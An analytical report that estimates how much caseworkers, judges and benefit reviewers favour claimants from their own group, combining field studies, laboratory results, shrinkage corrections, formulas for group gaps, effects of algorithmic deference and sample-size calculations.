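The Swiss study had many more cases and a real outcome, but offices did not assign jobseekers to caseworkers at random. Swedish offices that assign them by date of birth provide a better comparison. Cederlöf and colleagues found that having a caseworker who had worked in an industry similar to the jobseeker's raised the share who found a job within 180 days by 0.8 percentage points. Such a caseworker may know which firms are hiring or still have contacts there, so this effect is probably not favouritism. If inside knowledge of someone's trade adds less than a percentage point, the 3 points that Behncke and colleagues found for sharing a gender, age group and education level look rather high. Sharing a gender helped in Sweden but made no detectable difference by itself in Switzerland.

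The German and Italian professionals had to reject one person in every pair, so even a slight preference could decide the choice. The American estimate relies on guessing race from surnames. The Indian study best combines random assignment with a large sample, and it found almost no affinity bias. Judges differ from caseworkers in many ways, but this result alone makes it hard to argue that people with power over strangers always favour their own group by several points. The Israeli courts are the least typical setting in the table because of the violence at the time.

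### Own-group favouritism in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments usually compare how one person treats members of their own group and members of another. This measures the match effect too, because the four approval rates in its formula can also be grouped by reviewer:

$$m = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\{\left[p(A,A) - p(A,B)\right] + \left[p(B,B) - p(B,A)\right]\right\}$$

The first bracket is how much A reviewers favour A claimants, and the second is how much B reviewers favour B claimants.

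In experiments on cooperation, people favour their own group by about 0.32 standard deviations on average. The effect is stronger (0.42) when both sides depend on each other and weaker (0.19) when one person simply decides how much to give. A benefit reviewer gets nothing back from the claimant, so 0.19 is the more relevant figure. To convert it into percentage points, suppose that reviewers approve a claim when their impression of it passes some threshold, and that impressions follow a bell curve. A shift of $d$ standard deviations then changes an approval rate of $p_0$ to

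$$p_1 = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_0) + d\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. With $d = 0.19$, a rate of 50% becomes 57.5%, and a rate of 10% becomes 13.8%. So the laboratory would predict a match effect of 7.5 points for an even decision and nearly 4 for an unlikely one.

That is probably too high for a benefit office. Lane (2016), in *Discrimination in the laboratory*, pooled 441 results from 77 economics experiments and found significant discrimination between groups in only about a third of them. The other results may have missed real discrimination because the samples were too small. If the true effect were 0.2 standard deviations everywhere and every experiment compared two sets of 100 people, about 30% of results would be significant. But Lane's finding does suggest that the typical effect is modest.

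The differences between experiments matter more here than the average. Discrimination was weaker between ethnic groups or nationalities than between artificial groups created by the experimenters, so the largest effects were not for the groups that most concern a benefit agency. People tended to favour the opposite sex, so the match effect for gender was negative. Discrimination was much stronger when participants divided money between two passive people, one from each group. An official choosing between two applicants for one training place is in a similar position. Applicants don't compete in an ordinary claim, since approving one person's housing support takes nothing from the next person in the queue.

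Experiments with mock jurors are somewhat closer to official work, because jurors apply a rule to a stranger's case. Mitchell, Haw and colleagues (2005) reviewed these experiments in *Racial bias in mock juror decision-making*, after two earlier reviews had reached conflicting conclusions. Their result is relevant to affinity bias because they defined bias as treating people of another race worse, whichever race that was. They found a small but significant effect, which was larger under some conditions.

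There is good reason to expect less favouritism in a benefits office than in a laboratory game. A caseworker who favours their own group breaks the law in many countries, while a participant in a game usually breaks no rule by doing so. Barr, Lane and Nosenzo (2017) found that people's willingness to discriminate depended partly on how socially inappropriate it was. However, the Israeli judges showed favouritism despite a norm against it.

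### Correcting for chance and selective publication

Noisy studies need a larger correction than precise ones. A common method is shrinkage, which pulls each estimate toward what one would have expected before seeing it. Let $x$ be a study's estimate, $\sigma$ its standard error, $\mu$ the prior expectation and $\tau$ the standard deviation of true effects between settings. The corrected estimate is

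$$\hat{m} = wx + (1-w)\mu, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

A precise study has a weight $w$ close to 1 and hardly moves. A very noisy one ends up near $\mu$.

A reasonable starting value for $\mu$ is a match effect of about 1 point, roughly what remained in earlier court studies after Ash and colleagues corrected for unpublished results. The variation in true effects between settings is harder to estimate, so the table uses two values for it.

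| Study | Estimate | Standard error | Corrected, $\tau = 2$ | Corrected, $\tau = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Danish caseworkers** | 4.5 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| **Swiss employment offices** | 3 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| **German and Italian professionals** | 7 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| **American local offices** | 6 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.8 |

With $\tau = 2$, an effect of 10 points like the Israeli one would be almost impossible, which suggests that 2 is too small unless courts in a conflict zone belong in a separate category. With $\tau = 4$, we would expect reviewers in quite a few offices to be clearly harsher toward their own group. Studies have rarely found this, although one did among juvenile court judges in Louisiana.

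Shrinkage reduces the effect of chance on the estimates, but it does not remove errors in a study's design, such as the non-random allocation in Switzerland, or make an email equivalent to a benefit decision.

Registered reports can help avoid exaggerated estimates in the first place. A journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the results, so a finding of no effect doesn't go unpublished. Yang, Schulz and colleagues (2024) used this format to compare bias toward arbitrary groups with bias toward relatives and compatriots. A study of caseworkers could use it too.

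### Plausible ranges for two kinds of decision

The ranges below are judgments about an ordinary office in a country at peace. There is roughly a one-in-ten chance that the true match effect lies beyond the "low" and "high" values.

| Kind of decision | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Routine, rule-bound claims** | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| **Discretionary decisions** | 0 | 2 | 6 |

For discretionary decisions, the corrected estimates run from 1.6 to 5.7 points. The central figure of 2 is near the bottom of that range because the Swiss effect includes whatever jobseekers did for themselves once they had a caseworker they trusted, and because choosing between two near-strangers leaves more room for preference than assessing a case file does. The high figure of 6 is close to the effect found among German and Italian professionals when no rule constrained them. Bias might approach that level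 in an office where officials distribute a small hardship fund by their own sense of who deserves it. The low figure is zero because Indian judges, who also have considerable discretion, showed little or no bias.

For routine claims, the estimate also has to account for the share that involve judgment. A reviewer who likes a claimant can't change whether her savings are below the limit, but may decide whether to phone her about a missing payslip or believe her account of a cash deposit. If a quarter of claims involve such judgments and the match effect in those claims is 2 points, the effect across all claims is 0.5 points. If a third involve them and the match effect is 6 points, the overall effect is 2 points. These shares are guesses, but an agency could replace them with its own figures by having two reviewers independently decide the same sample of claims and counting how often they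 disagree.

The ranges apply to decisions where approvals and denials are both fairly common. If the odds ratio stays the same, a small effect in percentage points is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the approval rate, so an effect of 2 points at a rate of 50% shrinks to about 0.7 points at 10%. A match effect of 2 points would be serious favouritism in an appeals office that reverses 5% of denials.

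Adding a fixed amount for stereotype bias to these ranges would not give a total for discrimination, because even the direction of stereotype bias varies. In one vignette experiment, Danish caseworkers recommended sanctions more often for clients with Middle Eastern names. But Petersen (2021), in *Disciplining the strong?*, found that Danish caseworkers with highly vulnerable clients were less likely to sanction those of non-Western origin. Both groups worked amid the same national debate about immigration, so the difference may come from the clients they normally see.

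### From a match effect to a gap between groups

A match effect harms a group only if its members meet fewer reviewers of their own kind than other claimants do. Suppose a share $s$ of reviewers belongs to group A, chance decides who reviews each claim, and both groups of reviewers favour their own equally. Claimants from A then meet an own-group reviewer with probability $s$, and claimants from B with probability $1-s$. The gap in approval rates between equally strong claims is

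$$sm - (1-s)m = (2s-1)m$$

With $s = 0.8$ and $m = 2$, the gap is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 percentage points. An office reviewing 2,000 denials from group B would therefore reverse 24 fewer than if it reviewed 2,000 equally strong denials from group A. The difference is 6 reversals at the central value for routine claims and 72 at the high value for discretionary decisions.

The gap of 24 reversals could come from undeserved wins or from wrongful losses. If reviewers are correct toward strangers and too generous to their own group, affinity adds 32 undeserved reversals for A and 8 for B. If they are correct toward their own group and too harsh toward the other, A loses 8 deserved reversals and B loses 32. Experiments on cooperation suggest that people mostly favour their own group rather than set out to harm others, which would make the first case more common. That case would still be unfair to B, but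 stricter checks on approvals would do more to correct it than extra appeals would.

With $s = 0.5$, the gap between the groups vanishes, but a claimant's chances still depend on the luck of who reviews the case. Of 2,000 claimants, about 1,000 get a reviewer from their own group, and about 20 more of them win than among the other 1,000, a difference of about 2 percentage points. Matching is a small part of that luck. Swedish caseworkers with similar clients sent between 71% and 97% of them to look for work on their own, a 26-point range unrelated to matching.

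The overall make-up of the staff can be a poor guide to the gap when reviewers and claimants live in different places. If $a$ is the share of A claimants who meet an A reviewer and $b$ is the share of B claimants who meet a B reviewer, the gap is $(a-b)m$. A country with equal numbers of reviewers from both groups could have $a = b = 0.9$ because of segregation, which gives no gap. It could also have $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0.3$ because managers assign A reviewers to the benefit that most people claim, which gives a gap of $0.4m$.

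An agency could also match people on purpose. Behncke and colleagues suggest assigning jobseekers to similar caseworkers, which would be easier in large offices. If everyone were matched, $a$ and $b$ would both be 1 and the gap would be zero. Matching might be a good policy for job counselling, where it may help people communicate. It would be a bad policy for deciding claims if the match effect is favouritism, because every claimant would then have a reviewer inclined to be too generous.

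When the two groups of reviewers do not behave symmetrically, a more general formula is safer. Let $g_A$ be the gap in favour of A claimants among A reviewers and $g_B$ the gap in their favour among B reviewers. The total is

$$G = s\,g_A + (1-s)\,g_B$$

In the Danish vignette, $g_A$ was 9 points and $g_B$ was about zero. If 9% of caseworkers belong to the minority, as in the population, $G$ is 8.2 points. Raising their share to 20% would reduce $G$ to 7.2 points, and raising it to 50% would reduce it to 4.5. So changing how majority caseworkers decide would help sooner than recruiting more minority caseworkers, which would work slowly and mostly through the affinity part of the gap.

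### How deference limits affinity bias

Reviewers who always accept an algorithm's decision can't favour anybody. Suppose an algorithm makes the first decision, and reviewers can only turn denials into approvals. If they overturn a share $v_A$ of denials from group A and $v_B$ from group B, the gap they add among denied claimants is

$$v_A - v_B \le v_A$$

because $v_B$ cannot be less than zero. An office that overturns 3% of one group's denials and fewer of the other's can't add more than 3 points, however prejudiced its staff are. The limit covers stereotype bias as well as affinity bias.

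Real gaps should be far below the theoretical maximum. The German and Italian professionals' preference for their own nationality corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.3. If reviewers with the same preference overturn 2% of denials on average, being matched with an own-group reviewer raises a claimant's chance of success by only about 0.5 percentage points. A 2-point effect would require unusually strong favouritism. If half of all claimants meet an own-group reviewer, reviewers would have to overturn 3% of denials from their own group and 1% from the other to keep the same average.

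The limit is looser if reviewers can also turn approvals into denials. Let $u$ be the share of a group's claims that reviewers move to approval and $w$ the share they move to denial. The gap they add in favour of group A is

$$(u_A - w_A) - (u_B - w_B) \le u_A + w_B$$

If an office overrides the algorithm to approve 3% of one group's claims and reject 4% of the other's, affinity bias could add up to 7 percentage points to the gap between the groups' approval rates. Limits calculated from overrides do not cover what officials do before the decision, such as helping one person complete a form but not another.

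Getting officials to question an algorithm more often reduces automation bias but lets affinity bias affect more decisions. With the same odds ratio of 1.3, raising the override rate from 2% to 20% increases the match effect from about 0.5 to about 4.5 percentage points.

Deference is not necessarily better for the minority, even though it keeps the gap smaller. Suppose an office where 80% of reviewers belong to group A reviews 2,000 denials from each group. At the low override rate, reviewers reverse about 43 denials for A and 37 for B. At the high rate, they reverse about 427 and 373. If most of the reversals are correct, group B is much better off at the high rate despite the wider gap. If the algorithm was usually right, reviewers at the high rate have made hundreds of mistakes and distributed them unfairly between the groups. An agency therefore has to check whether its overrides are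 correct before it can judge whether a growing gap is acceptable.

### How many cases a study would need

To detect a difference of $\delta$ between two equal groups of cases with 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level, a study needs about

$$n = \frac{15.7\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

cases in each group, where $p$ is the average approval rate. For a match effect, one group consists of claims with an own-group reviewer and the other of claims without. Detecting 2 points takes about 3,500 cases per group at a base rate of 10% and about 9,800 at 50%. Detecting the half point that seems most likely for routine claims takes 16 times as many, or about 57,000 and 157,000.

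These figures assume equal numbers of claims for all four combinations of reviewer and claimant. If only a tenth of reviewers and a tenth of claimants belong to the minority, detecting a 2-point effect at a base rate of 50% takes about 151,000 claims in total instead of 19,600.

When each reviewer handles many claims, the study also has to allow for differences between reviewers. Differences in general leniency largely cancel if each reviewer sees claimants from both groups, but reviewers also differ in how much they favour their own group. Suppose this varies with a standard deviation of 5 points. With 50 reviewers, half from each group, the average has a standard error of 5/√50 ≈ 0.7 points. Detecting an effect of 2 points with 80% power requires a total standard error of about 0.7 or less. This leaves practically no allowance for chance differences between claims, so a study with 50 reviewers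 would need an impractically large number of claims. With 200 reviewers, it would need only about a third more claims than the formula gives.

Most of the main studies were too small to detect effects of this size. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's studies had 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, or about 300 to 670 for each of two versions. That is less than a fifth of the 3,500 needed at a similar base rate, and the studies also included too few minority reviewers to measure a match effect. The smallest match effect that a study had an 80% chance of detecting was about 13 points for the Danish caseworkers, 10 for the American emails, 6 for the German and Italian professionals and just under 4 for the Swiss jobseekers. Only the study of Indian court records, with over 5 million cases, could reliably detect an effect of half a point.

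Existing records could improve on this without a new experiment. A match effect of just over 1 point would be detectable in Rambjer's 130,705 Swedish decisions if the records included the caseworkers' country of birth. This assumes that 10% of the caseworkers and 30% of the jobseekers were immigrants, and that caseworkers varied no more than in the example above. Those decisions concern programme places, which not every jobseeker wants, so sanctions would be a more useful outcome if the records include them.

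The Danish project *Inequalities in Individual Interactions between Caseworkers and Unemployed Clients* could change the ranges most, because it covers ethnic matches among a whole country's jobseekers. If it found that an ethnic match changed the chance of a sanction by 0.5 points (interval 0 to 1), the central figure for discretionary decisions should fall from 2 to below 1, and the high figure to about 2. A precise estimate of 4 points would raise the central figure to nearly 4 and make a routine effect of zero much less likely. Results for job finding alone should change the ranges less, since a jobseeker who gets on well with a caseworker may simply search harder.
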